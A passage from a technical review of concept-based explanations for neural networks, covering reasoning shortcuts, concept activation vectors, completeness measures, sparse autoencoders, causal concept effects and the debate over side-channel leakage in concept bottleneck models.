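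Chen and Zhao's model takes the graph's structure as given. After a correction, it combines the encoder's factorised prediction, with the corrected values filled in, with the distribution that the causal graph predicts for the same correction:

$$p(c\mid x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{encoder}}(c\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\;p_{\text{graph}}(c)^{\alpha}$$

On familiar images, this method did about as well as others. When the test images were upside down, it beat the second-best model by 23% on pairs of digits after one correction and by 24% on faces after two. With α set to 0.9 for these tests, the prediction relied mostly on the graph. A high α works when a shift spoils the images but leaves the relations among concepts intact, but it could do harm if those relations changed.

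Causal models also treat a correction as a change to the concept in the world, so it changes only the predictions for the concept's effects. But a person who corrects a mistake is usually reporting a fact, which is also evidence about the concept's causes. For example, learning that a patient has lung cancer should raise the probability that the patient smokes. Both experiments corrected causes before their effects, so they provide little evidence of how much harm this omission does.

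### Rival readings of the same labels

The factorised form causes a different problem in neuro-symbolic models that learn only from labels, because these models are prone to reasoning shortcuts, where they predict the right labels from the wrong concepts. When the data are consistent with both the right interpretation of the concepts and a wrong one, a reliable model should divide its probability between them.

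*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) examines when a factorised model can represent the true distribution over concepts. It can if the image determines the concepts, but it generally can't if part of the scene is hidden, as when something blocks a self-driving car's view. Even when the model can represent the true distribution, training may not find it.

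Their example uses pairs of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, where the label is whether they differ. Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gives the same labels. For two different digits, a model aware of this would give probability one half to (0,1) and one half to (1,0). In a factorised model, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1. The model can be certain of the label only if it never reads the two digits as equal:

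$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)=0$$

Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero, which leaves only a = 1, b = 0 or a = 0, b = 1. The model must therefore assign all its probability to one reading. Setting a and b to one half would express the uncertainty about the digits, but would give the correct label a probability of only one half. In 20 training runs, the factorised model always learned the labels, but in 11 of them it learned the swapped digits with high confidence.

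Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. A factorised model can spread its probability over a set of rival readings only if the set fixes the values of some concepts and includes every combination of values for the rest. The labels then carry no information about the concepts that vary. The model can represent every possible division of probability among the readings only if there are at most two and they differ in just one concept.

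*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken and colleagues, 2024) proved that training pushes factorised models towards overconfidence, and that the best solutions are usually disconnected from one another. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) questioned whether this matters in typical tasks. In their example, the label marks pairs in which both digits are 1, and a factorised model learned the digits better than a more flexible one. Van Krieken and colleagues replied that this task has no shortcuts, since a model can learn the 1s from those pairs and then work out the 0s.

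They compared models on both tasks, and every model below predicted more than 99% of labels correctly. The joint model has a separate output for each pair of digits. The "even" loss rewards spreading probability equally over all the pairs that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model and loss | No shortcut: concept accuracy | No shortcut: calibration error | Shortcut: calibration error |
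|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, standard | 99.9% | 0.2% | 55.0% |
| Joint, standard | 69.3% | 29.7% | 45.0% |
| Joint, even | 75.7% | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| Autoregressive, standard | 99.9% | 0.1% | 55.0% |
| Autoregressive, even | 88.8% | 15.0% | 10.2% |

No model did best on both tasks. With the standard loss, the autoregressive model was as overconfident as the factorised one, so being able to represent dependence was not enough to prevent overconfidence. The even loss removed most of the overconfidence but lowered concept accuracy on the task without shortcuts.

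*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) stresses that independence is a modelling choice and that many neuro-symbolic systems can represent dependent concepts. DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic programming language, starts from independent random choices, but its rules can give concepts shared causes. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that programmers can add variables for these shared causes, but point out that the fixed programs in common benchmarks don't include them.

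### Revealing concepts step by step

Autoregressive encoders are hard to use with these models because training has to sum over all the concept combinations that fit a label, which is much easier when the concepts are independent. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) keeps the independence assumption within each step of a longer process. The model starts with every concept hidden, predicts the hidden ones independently, reveals some of them, and predicts the rest again given those. For the blurred photograph, it might reveal fur first and then give scales a probability of zero. If it revealed both at once, it could still produce an animal with fur and scales, so it matters that each step reveals only a few concepts.

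On a digit-addition task with built-in shortcuts, the method reduced calibration error from about 70% for factorised models to 4.6% and raised concept accuracy from 43% to 71%. It also scaled to finding the lowest-cost route across a map of 900 squares, where it was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the best factorised model with the same five cost levels.

Better calibration did not always mean accurate concepts. On a second digit task, calibration error was only 2.6%, but concept accuracy was 20%. On dashcam images, the diffusion model's calibration error was 18.9%, about half that of a factorised model. An ensemble of factorised models did slightly better, at 16.0%. Averaging factorised models breaks the independence assumption, because different members can confidently predict different concepts.

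## Explaining a model that is already trained

Many classifiers have no concept layer, and their users can't always retrain them. Explaining such a model means treating it as fixed and asking what its output Ŷ = f(X) depends on, where f is the whole model, from image to prediction. The true label no longer matters, which changes what screening off requires.

### Screening off the model's output

The concepts screen off the output if Ŷ is independent of X given C. A deterministic model leaves no uncertainty about its prediction once the image is known, so for the predicted class

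$$I(\hat Y;X\mid C)=H(\hat Y\mid C)-H(\hat Y\mid X,C)=H(\hat Y\mid C)$$

This is zero only if the concepts determine the prediction, so any two images with the same concept values must get exactly the same output, even when that output is a probability. With ten binary concepts, the model could produce at most 1,024 different outputs. Few networks trained on pixels meet this condition.

The condition for the true label is more lenient, because labels can vary among images with the same concepts as long as the variation is unrelated to the image. Either condition can hold without the other. In the clinic example, spurs and screws agree in 90% of patients. If the clinic refers patients only for spurs and the model detects screws, the label is independent of the image given "spur", but 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about the model's output. If the clinic refers patients for a spur or a screw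 and the model detects only spurs, "spur" determines the output but leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the label.

Even a perfect model can fail the strict condition. In the earlier example, a spur raises the chance of severe arthritis from 20% to 90%. The best possible prediction is 90% for a knee whose spur is clearly visible, but about 63% for a knee whose x-ray is so blurred that a spur is only 62% probable. These predictions differ even if both knees have spurs. Many methods therefore replace the annotated concepts with values computed from the network's own activations.

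### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. Choose a layer of the network, and write φ(x) for its activations and h for the rest of the network, so that f(x) = h(φ(x)). To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra":

1. Collect images of striped things and random other images, and record the layer's activations for both.
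2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the unit vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
3. For each zebra image, calculate how fast the zebra score rises when the activations move slightly along v. This is the directional derivative ∇h_zebra(φ(x)) · v.
4. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra images for which this derivative is positive.

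Even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random sets and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. The method requires no retraining, and they defined some concepts with only 30 images from a search engine.

A concept's direction can easily include a correlated feature. Suppose one unit in a layer equals 1 for a spur, another equals 1 for a screw, and the rest of the network uses only the screw unit. One variant of the method takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. In knees with spurs, the spur unit is higher by 1 on average and the screw unit by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which gives the normalized direction (0.78, 0.62). Moving along it raises the screw unit and therefore the referral score, so the TCAV score for "spur" is 1 even though the rest of the network doesn't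 use the spur unit. A linear classifier can also give a direction that includes the screw unit if the spur unit is noisy, because the screw unit then helps separate the two groups.

Kim and colleagues' examples show this mixing. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. They regard overlap between related concepts as natural, and suggest training a vector to distinguish one concept from another, such as brown hair from black. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* proposes orthogonal vectors, such as those for "beard" and "necktie" in photographs of celebrities, but orthogonal vectors can carry related information. For example, the spur and screw units are at right angles but agree in 90% of patients.

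High accuracy in detecting the concept doesn't rule out such a mixture. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers for 148 objects, such as horses, on the activations of a standard image network. For each object, they then collected images that the classifier had wrongly marked as containing it and trained a second classifier with those as the positive examples. The second classifier was trained without any images of the object, but it detected the object almost as well, with an average accuracy of 74% compared with 81% for the first. The two classifiers' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical), higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is expected, because the second classifier's positive examples were the first one's errors.

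### Encoded or used

A network can also encode a feature that has no effect on its predictions. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICON decomposition* with a skin-cancer classifier and a microscope-lens artefact added to photographs. One model had never seen the artefact in training, so it could not have learned to use it as a clue to melanoma. They audited that model on datasets in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, a linear probe assigned more importance to the artefact, as much as 12% of the total across all concepts. CAVs also assigned it substantial importance.

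Their alternative divides the variance of a layer's activations among the concepts and the true label, and assigns any shared variance to whichever contributes most. It attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the artefact. Across models that had learned to use the artefact to different degrees, its share of the final layer's variance rose to 43%. Early layers encoded the artefact in both kinds of model, but the unaffected model filtered it out before the final layers.

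Assigning shared variance to the strongest contributor is a convention, though, and it can't separate two concepts that always occur together. The method also reports how much variance the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder may mean that a concept is missing or that the layer encodes a listed concept nonlinearly. The remainder doesn't measure how much of the prediction is unexplained, because part of a layer's variance may have no effect on the output.

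### Recovering the model's accuracy from concepts

A high TCAV score shows that a concept is related to a prediction but, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out, not that the chosen concepts are enough to explain it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for this purpose. They project the activations onto the concept directions to get a list of concept scores, v(x). A function g, which they train, maps these scores back to activations, and the rest of the original network, h, turns those into a prediction. The completeness score is

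$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g P\big(Y=\arg\max_k h_k(g(v(X)))\big)-a_r}{P\big(Y=\arg\max_k f_k(X)\big)-a_r}$$

where a_r is the accuracy of random guessing and "sup" means the best value over all functions g. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they recover the model's full accuracy.

Their example shows how much a single missing concept can matter. Suppose ten concepts are independent fair coins, and the model's output is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1. All ten give a score of 1, but any nine give a score of 0, because the last coin can always reverse the answer. They divide the credit using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each concept adds to the score over every possible order of adding them. Here each concept gets a tenth of the credit.

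They also search for concepts that maximise completeness, with a penalty that encourages each concept to match similar pieces of text or image. For a film review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, or about 88.8% accuracy. The phrases closest to one of these concepts included "wasting my time", and appending such phrases to reviews lowered the average positive score from 0.516 to 0.103. In an animal classifier, one discovered concept was a grassy texture, which was important for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

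Although the score is meant to explain the model, Y in the formula is the true label. Suppose the clinic refers patients for spurs and the model detects screws, so it is 90% accurate. If the layer also encodes spurs, the spur concept predicts the label perfectly and scores (1 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.25. It has "recovered" more than the model's full accuracy while disagreeing with the model on one patient in ten. Replacing Y with Ŷ fixes this. For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the concept-dependent part of the score then has a simple form, which *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives. With predictions coded as +1 and −1, it is

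$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{c}P(C=c)\,\big|\mathbb E[\hat Y\mid C=c]\big|$$

This is how often one can guess the prediction correctly from the concept alone, and calculating it doesn't require training g.

### Reconstruction and sparse autoencoders

In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) measure completeness against the model's own outputs. An encoder e turns the activations into concept values, Ĉ = e(φ(X)), and a decoder d tries to rebuild the activations from them. This gives three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

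- Reconstruction error compares the original activations φ(X) with the rebuilt ones, d(Ĉ).
- Fidelity error compares the model's output f(X) with h(d(Ĉ)), the output that the rest of the network gives for the rebuilt activations.
- Completeness error compares f(X) with r(Ĉ), where r is the best possible function for recovering the output from the concept values.

They are related by

$$\text{completeness error}\ \le\ \text{fidelity error}\ \le\ L\times\text{reconstruction error}$$

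The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and applying h is one candidate for r, so the best candidate can't do worse. The second holds if h never magnifies the difference between two activation vectors by more than a factor of L. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the other two errors are at most 0.3.

For a single numerical output, the best function r returns the average output for each combination of concept values, so the completeness error is the square root of 𝔼[Var(f(X) | Ĉ)]. This error is zero exactly when the concept values determine the output, which is again the strict condition for screening off. If the model outputs 1 for a spur or a screw and the only concept is an accurate "spur" concept, the error is √0.045, or about 0.21.

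Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on an image classifier, using 5, 25 or 50 concepts from five discovery methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper bound before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most reconstruction errors were in directions that barely affect the rest of the network, so poor reconstruction doesn't show that the concepts are incomplete.

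The theorem also covers sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them. It is trained without concept labels, so researchers name the features afterwards by looking at inputs that activate them.

Good reconstruction therefore guarantees that the features retain most of what the model needs for its predictions, but not that anyone can understand them. For example, if every neuron in the layer counted as a concept, reconstruction would be exact and the completeness error zero, yet nobody would have learned what any neuron responds to. Sparsity may make features easier to name, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees don't establish readability. They also cite SAEBench, a benchmark in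 which better scores on the usual metrics for sparse autoencoders did not always lead to better results on practical tests of interpretability.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that most learned features in its experiments captured only one concept, but each concept was generally spread over several features. This makes features harder to name, because one that responds only to beards may account for just part of what the model encodes about them. Linear probes still identified correlated concepts about as well as uncorrelated ones until the correlation between a pair exceeded 0.5 in the training data, and one type of autoencoder remained reliable even when two concepts always occurred together.

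### Testing by betting

Importance scores don't come with an error rate. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, instead test whether a model's output depends on a concept. Let Z_j measure how strongly concept j is present in the network's activations, and let Z_{−j} hold the values of the other listed concepts. They define three null hypotheses, each of which says that the concept is unimportant in a particular sense:

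- Global: Ŷ ⊥ Z_j. Across all images, the prediction is unrelated to the concept.
- Global conditional: Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Z_{−j}. The concept adds nothing once the other listed concepts are known. For example, "stick" may be related to the prediction "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.
- Local conditional: for one image, and a chosen set of its other concept values, also fixing concept j at its observed value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged.

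The test is a sequence of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of K₀ = 1, and after each round

$$K_t=K_{t-1}(1+b_t\kappa_t)$$

where b_t is the fraction staked and κ_t, between −1 and 1, is the payoff. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payoff is zero, and the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep false alarms to 5%, one rejects the hypothesis when wealth reaches 20. A bettor who staked half their wealth each time and always won the full payoff would get there in eight rounds. Strong dependence tends to end the test sooner, so the number of rounds also gives a ranking of the concepts.

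The payoffs come from comparing real data with altered data. The global test swaps the concept values of two images. If the concept and the prediction are unrelated, the swapped pairs look just like the real ones. The bettor tries to tell them apart with a scoring function based on earlier rounds, and gains when the real pairs score higher. The conditional test replaces Z_j with a random draw from its distribution given the other concepts. Assuming that this distribution is known avoids Shah and Peters's impossibility result. With real images, Teneggi and Sulam have to estimate it, so the 5% guarantee depends on the accuracy of their estimate.

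The tests were first checked on simulated numbers, then applied to a network that counts coloured digits. By design, the number of green fives affected the number of red threes only in images with at least one orange three. The local test recovered this pattern from the network's predictions, while heat maps highlighted only the red threes.

They then tested eight vision-language models on photographs of animals, using ten attributes that each animal has and ten that it lacks. They treated the ten highest-ranked attributes as important and compared them with the annotations. The F1 score was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a bottleneck model fitted to the same networks. Choosing ten of the twenty at random would score 0.5 on average, so only the global test was clearly better than chance. An animal's attributes are also an imperfect standard, because a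 model may rely on other attributes.

On the CUB birds, the local test's F1 score reached 0.93. For this experiment, Teneggi and Sulam used the annotated concepts and compared activations from photographs with matching annotations. Birds with orange bills may also share other features, so the prediction could change with the annotation even if the network didn't respond to the bill.

### Concepts left off the list

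The conditional test compares a concept only with the others on the list. Suppose a model refers exactly the patients with screws, and the list contains "spur" and "narrowed joint", where narrowing is unrelated to spurs or screws. Given the joint's state, the spur still provides 0.53 bits of information about the prediction, so with enough data the spur will test as important. Adding "screw" to the list reduces this to zero, but the first result would not show that a concept was missing. Similarly, every concept on a list could be unimportant while an unlisted one determines all the predictions.

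A concept can also appear unimportant because the list contains a near-duplicate of it. If the list includes both "bone spur" and "osteophyte", the medical term for the same thing, neither adds information once the other is known, even if the model relies on bone spurs alone. Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that the concepts a user lists may not be the most informative.

### Causal concept effects

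Statistical dependence also doesn't show what would happen if the concept changed. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a binary concept as

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb E[f(X)\mid do(C=0)]$$

where do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the scene that produces the image (not changing a value inside the model), while leaving the other concepts as they were. The definition assumes that one can change a concept alone, which is impossible if, for example, two concepts are mutually exclusive.

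The observed difference, 𝔼[f(X) | C = 1] − 𝔼[f(X) | C = 0], can be much larger than the causal effect. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using bars whose colour, red or green, correlated with their orientation. They could measure the causal effect of colour by recolouring each bar.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal effect of colour | Observed difference | TCAV score |
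|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier did not use colour. With equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a classifier that uses only orientation will predict "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars. In the other rows, colour did affect the classifier, but by less than the observed difference.

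A model can use a concept even if the concept's average effect is zero. If a model refers patients who have a spur or a narrowed joint but not both, adding a spur causes a referral when the joint is normal and prevents one when it is narrowed. If half the patients have narrowed joints, the two effects average to zero.

Images usually can't be edited as cleanly as a coloured bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. For the bars in the last row, generating both images from scratch gave an estimate of 0.59, close to the true 0.58, but altering existing images gave only 0.30. The estimates rely on the generator separating the concept from everything correlated with it, which the data can't confirm. To help detect a bad generator, Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the class label has a large effect and that a meaningless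 random concept has none.

### Concept effects in text

When the input is text, a language model can write the altered version. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use this in *LIBERTy* to test explanations of language models. They specify a causal model of how each text is produced, change one concept, let the change affect any concepts that depend on it, and have a language model write the resulting text. Comparing the responses of the model being explained to the original and altered texts gives a reference effect for judging explanations. They tested a wide range of explanation methods on five models and found substantial room for improvement.

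These reference effects can differ from the effect Goyal and colleagues define. Suppose an applicant's experience influences the salary they ask for. Changing only the experience measures its direct effect on a hiring model, while letting the salary request change with it measures the total effect. An explanation could estimate one effect correctly but not the other. The reference effects also depend on the assumptions that the causal model describes the texts of interest and that the language model makes no unintended changes.

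*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar idea to the reasons language models give for their answers. It calls an explanation faithful to the extent that the concepts it mentions are the ones that affect the answer. For example, explanations that mention only experience are unfaithful if changing an applicant's gender changes the hiring recommendation. The paper measures effects separately for each question, so opposite effects in different questions don't cancel out.

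Estimating effects from existing texts, without rewriting them, requires stronger assumptions. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) discusses these assumptions for real-world outcomes, such as the effect of a course description on enrolment. Almost no description occurs twice, so one can't estimate the effect of an exact wording. One can estimate the effect of a feature such as formality, but only if some comparable courses have formal descriptions and others have informal ones, a requirement called overlap. The paper also assumes that the numerical representation gives every observed text a different value, because two texts with the same representation could have different effects.

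Adjusting for the rest of the text can destroy the overlap. Wibisono and Wang cite Tierney and colleagues (2025), who argue that this happens when the representation used for the adjustment encodes the feature under study. If the representation reveals whether a description is formal, no formal description has an informal one with the same representation to compare it with. A researcher studying a language model can avoid this problem by running the model on rewritten texts. But making a description more formal may also make it longer or less specific, and the measured effect then includes the effects of those changes.

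## Side channels and the dispute over whether leakage can be harmless

When the named concepts don't capture everything in the image that helps predict the label, a model can get the missing information through a side channel, a path from the image to the label predictor that bypasses those concepts. This violates the first premise of a faithful explanation, that the prediction passes only through the learned concepts. But the model no longer has to encode the extra information in the concept values, where a correction would erase it. Researchers disagree about whether this benefit is worth giving up the premise.

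### Unnamed concepts that can be averaged out

The side channel that Havasi and colleagues use consists of the same unnamed binary concepts, z, from which they estimate completeness. For an image x with annotated concepts c and label y, training maximises

$$\log p(c\mid x)+\log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\left[p(y\mid c,z)\right]$$

The first term rewards correct concepts, and the second rewards unnamed concepts that help predict the label once the annotated ones are known. Because the label predictor receives the true values of c during training, it can't learn to rely on extra information in their learned values.

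Suppose the clinic refers patients with a spur or a screw, and the model learns to detect screws with z. The model is always right when it uses both the spur concept and z. If the named concepts have to explain the prediction fully, the model can instead average over z. Since 10% of patients without a spur have a screw, the model gives each patient without a spur a 10% chance of referral, whether or not the x-ray shows a screw. Its accuracy is then 95%, the same as that of a model that uses only the spur concept.

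Havasi and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on only some of the bird and hospital concepts. The model was as accurate as a jointly trained soft model with the side channel on, and as accurate as a hard model that had no side channel when the side channel was averaged out. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might encode the label and make corrections useless, but this didn't happen. On the hospital records, corrections worked as well as in a model trained on every concept. On the birds, they were less effective when only one or two groups of concepts were corrected, but soon caught up as more were corrected.

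### Residual connections and concept embeddings

Other side channels are harder to remove. A residual connection passes a representation of the image directly to the label predictor. In the simplest version, the hybrid bottleneck, the predictor receives unnamed activations alongside the named concepts. A concept embedding model (CEM) puts the side channel inside the concepts' vectors. Each concept has two vectors, and correcting the concept selects one of them without changing what that vector contains.

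Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all these designs with one formula:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

Here z can be a list of activations, an embedding or even a choice between rules. One design learns a set of logical rules and uses the side channel to select one for each image. A user could read the rule "refer if there is a spur" but could not find out why the model selected it over "always refer".

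They therefore distinguish between two kinds of interpretability. A model is functionally interpretable if people can follow how it combines its inputs, and representation-interpretable if those inputs have human meanings. A linear layer that copies the label from one unnamed neuron has only the first property, and a deep network that uses only named concepts has only the second. Improving one can harm the other. For example, if the rule is to refer patients who have a spur or a narrowed joint but not both, a linear predictor needs the side channel even though the concept set is complete.

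Designers also have to decide whether the side channel should be independent of the concepts. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) tries to make the two independent by penalising either their correlation or their mutual information. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that they should be somewhat dependent, so that correcting a concept can also update the side channel, but not so dependent that the side channel only repeats the concepts.

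Independence doesn't make corrections safe either. Suppose the side channel in the clinic records whether the spur and the screw disagree. They disagree in 10% of patients with a spur and 10% of those without, so this value is independent of the spur. The rule "refer if there is a spur or a disagreement" is also always right. Now suppose the encoder mistakes a screw for a spur in a patient who has only the screw. It reports a spur and no disagreement, and the model correctly refers the patient. If a doctor then corrects the spur to "absent", the model's inputs show neither a spur nor a disagreement, so it withdraws the referral.

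### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by replacing z with a value that doesn't depend on the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same. With 1,000 test images, the inequality they use gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, though their example gives 2.

The score depends on what replaces z. Debot and Marra's simplest choice is to draw the replacement from z's distribution over the whole dataset. Half of the clinic's patients have a screw, so a patient without a spur would get a 50% chance of referral, compared with 10% using Havasi and colleagues' average. Since 50% is exactly on the borderline, the model agrees with its normal predictions for 55% of patients if it refers borderline cases and for 95% if it doesn't. Debot and Marra also let the model learn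 the replacement distribution during training, which could avoid this problem.

Existing models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Adding a penalty for differences between the two modes reduced this reliance and made interventions more effective. However, the score covers only the side channel, so a model whose "spur" value also encodes information about screws could score 100%.

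### Forcing each value to hold only its concept

The opposite course is to remove everything from a learned value except its own concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* does this with an information bottleneck, a training term that penalises a representation for keeping information it doesn't need. The quantity to reduce is I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j), the information that the learned value carries about the image beyond the annotated concept. The full objective, to be maximised, is

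$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log q(y\mid\hat c)+\beta\sum_j\log q(c_j\mid\hat c_j)-\gamma\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat c_j\mid x)\,\|\,q(\hat c_j\mid c_j)\big)\Big]$$

The first two terms reward correct labels and concepts, as in an ordinary joint bottleneck. In the third, D_KL measures how much the distribution the encoder produces for this image differs from a fixed one that depends only on the annotation. For a binary concept, the fixed distribution is a normal curve centred on 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder's distribution and the fixed one both have a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty is γ times half the squared distance between their centres.

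A knee with a screw and no spur should therefore get a value near −3, like any other knee without a spur. Moving the centre to −2 to signal the screw adds a penalty of γ/2. Smaller shifts add smaller penalties, but random noise makes them hard to detect. A code that depends on the difference between 0.98 and 0.99, like the one in the cat-and-dog example, would no longer work.

The penalty also applies to uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous image. If a blurred x-ray has a 50% chance of showing a spur, the encoder can't centre its value correctly for both possible annotations. I(Ĉ_j;X|C_j) can then reach zero only if the encoder discards information about spurs in other images too.

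The experiments left some of each dataset's features off the concept list. "Extra information" in the table is the share of uncertainty about the omitted, label-related features that the learned values remove beyond what the annotated concepts remove. MPI3D contains images of objects on a robot arm.

| Model | MPI3D: extra information / label accuracy | 3D shapes: extra information / label accuracy | Birds: extra information / label accuracy |
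|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0% / 100% | 45.5% / 100% | 3.8% / 77.4% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.1% / 100% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| CEM | 43.2% / 100% | 15.8% / 100% | 3.9% / 77.5% |
| Minimal bottleneck, low γ | 10.7% / 92.7% | 2.5% / 100% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
| Minimal bottleneck, medium γ | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 2.8% / 77.4% |
| Minimal bottleneck, high γ | 0.0% / 24.9% | 0.0% / 30.1% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

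The ordinary bottleneck also kept information about features irrelevant to the label, such as the viewing angle in the 3D shapes. The new penalty removed this information at every setting. Even at the highest setting, concept accuracy on the birds fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

A model can still leak when its extra information is low. On the 3D shapes, the concepts support a label accuracy of only about 30%, yet the low-γ model reached 100%. It must have been passing on the label itself, which the measure doesn't count because the label isn't one of the omitted features. Leakage largely stopped only at settings where accuracy collapsed. Removing it therefore reduced accuracy sharply on the two artificial datasets and much less on the birds, where the remaining concepts are more informative about the label.

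The paper suggests that future work add a separate variable for the missing label information. That variable would be a side channel, so even this strict approach might lead to the same separation that defenders of leakage recommend.

### The argument that leakage can be harmless

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The argument has three premises. First, real concept sets are usually incomplete. Second, an accurate model then needs information from outside the concepts, and users would not accept a large loss of accuracy. Third, a model can keep this information separate, so that people can still read and correct the concepts. Leakage that meets this last requirement is "benign".

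Benign leakage has two conditions. For a model with a single side channel Z, they are

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;Z\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$
$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y;\hat C_i\mid Z,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

where the subscript −i means all the concepts except concept i. Sufficiency requires the side channel to hold all the label information that the image has and the concepts lack. Localisation requires what a concept says about the label to be in that concept's own value, where a correction can reach it.

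The proposed way to achieve sufficiency is to add a loss, L_int, to the usual training objective. It is the label error after replacing every learned concept by its true value. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest average log loss it can reach is

$$H(Y\mid C,Z)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;Z\mid C)$$

Training can't change H(Y|C), which depends only on the data, so it can reduce this loss only by increasing I(Y;Z|C). In the clinic, the spur alone leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty about referral, and a side channel that detects screws removes all of it.

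The proof assumes that a correction changes only the named part of the representation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises, but does not prove, that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Under this hypothesis, it is simpler for a label predictor to read each concept where corrections put it than for the encoder to store a second copy elsewhere.

In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no penalty for concept errors, but computed the loss L_int with 22 of its neurons overwritten by the true concept values. Correcting those neurons then improved the network's predictions. Before correction, the neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, well above chance but below the 0.94 of models trained directly on the concepts.

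The hybrid bottleneck in the earlier result with 22 bird concepts was also trained with L_int. It had 500 unnamed activations, reached 73.3% accuracy against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and responded well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models used the concepts by listing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, which was possible because both label predictors were linear. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 inputs. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent one.

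The loss also made several other leaky models respond to corrections on this task, but it can't help if corrections destroy the extra information. Joint bottlenecks with no side channel, trained with L_int on 9 of the 85 concepts in an animal dataset, started out more accurate than independent ones but initially lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked values. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed activations when training on a dataset of 717 types of scene, with about 20 photographs of each, to stop the models from memorising photographs and ignoring the concepts.

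### What the user can't see

The critics' strongest example is the biopsy model that Parisini and colleagues describe, whose value for tumour grade contains hidden evidence of the cancer's spread. Putting that evidence in a separate side channel solves one problem, because a doctor can then correct the grade without erasing the evidence.

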